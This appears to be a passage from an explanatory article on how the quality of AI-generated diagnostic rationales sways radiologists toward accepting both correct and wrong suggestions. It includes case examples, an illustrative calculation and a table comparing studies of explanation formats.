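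Better-argued suggestions had opposite effects depending on whether they were right. Readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion when its rationale was of higher quality, with an odds ratio of 0.79. They were also more likely to accept a wrong one, with an odds ratio of 1.71. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which they change.)

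Two of the team's cases illustrate this. A 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In a man with diabetes, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of the five readers were wrong at first, but all five were right after reading the rationale.

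To see how the two effects compare, suppose that with weaker rationales, readers reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. With stronger rationales, the odds ratios would change these to about 16% and 42%. The number of decisions affected then depends on the model's accuracy:

| Per 100 suggestions | Model right 76% of the time | Model right 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Additional correct suggestions accepted | 2.7 | 0.9 |
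| Additional wrong suggestions accepted | 2.9 | 9.0 |

The starting rates are invented, so the totals are only an illustration. They show that even when a model is right three times out of four, a better argument could lead readers to accept as many additional wrong diagnoses as additional correct ones.

More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers who were more confident in their own judgement (0.80). If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 0.54 would reduce that to about 19%. This counts against the idea that explanations would mainly help clinicians without specialist knowledge, since those clinicians were the most likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the explanation was persuasive.

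The team did not assign the quality of the rationales at random, so something else may explain part of the pattern. A wrong diagnosis is easier to argue for when the patient's disease resembles it, and readers would be more likely to make that mistake anyway. No group saw the models' suggestions without a rationale. The cases came from a teaching collection, according to RT Medical, and such cases tend to be harder than everyday work.

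RT Medical, which sells imaging software, recommends that radiologists record their own diagnosis before consulting a model, so that they have a firm opinion to compare with the model's explanation. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy most when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis. Both can be right if early advice has more influence, whether it is correct or not. The best order would then depend on how often the software is wrong.

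### The studies compared

The table lists what each experiment compared and how the explanation changed the results. Differences are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Explanation | Compared with | Effect with correct advice | Effect with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map | The same predictions alone | +1.5 | +2.3, not significant |
| Johns Hopkins experiment | Boxes drawn by radiologists | Prototypes chosen by radiologists | +7.5 | −2.5, not significant |
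| Gaube's team, as reported by Morton | Annotations on the X-ray | Advice without annotations | Significant gain for non-radiologists only | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues | Named and highlighted skin features | The same system's diagnosis alone | About +1 overall, not significant | Included in the overall figure |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Boxes from an interpretable model | No AI, and predictions alone | Faster overall, and more accurate on difficult decisions | Included in the overall result |
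| Rainey and colleagues | Heat map before the diagnosis | The same people before the map | 0 | −3.5 |
| Nady and colleagues | Grad-CAM heat map | The same radiologists' first reading | +3.2 overall | Probably too few errors to tell |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Boxes placed by researchers | No boxes | +13.5 to +21.9 | −8.3 to −41.6 with false boxes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step written reasons | Short answer | Radiologists followed it more often | Radiologists followed it about as often |
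| Seoul experiment, as reported by AuntMinnie | Higher-quality written rationale | Lower-quality rationale | Fewer rejections (odds ratio 0.79) | More acceptances (odds ratio 1.71) |
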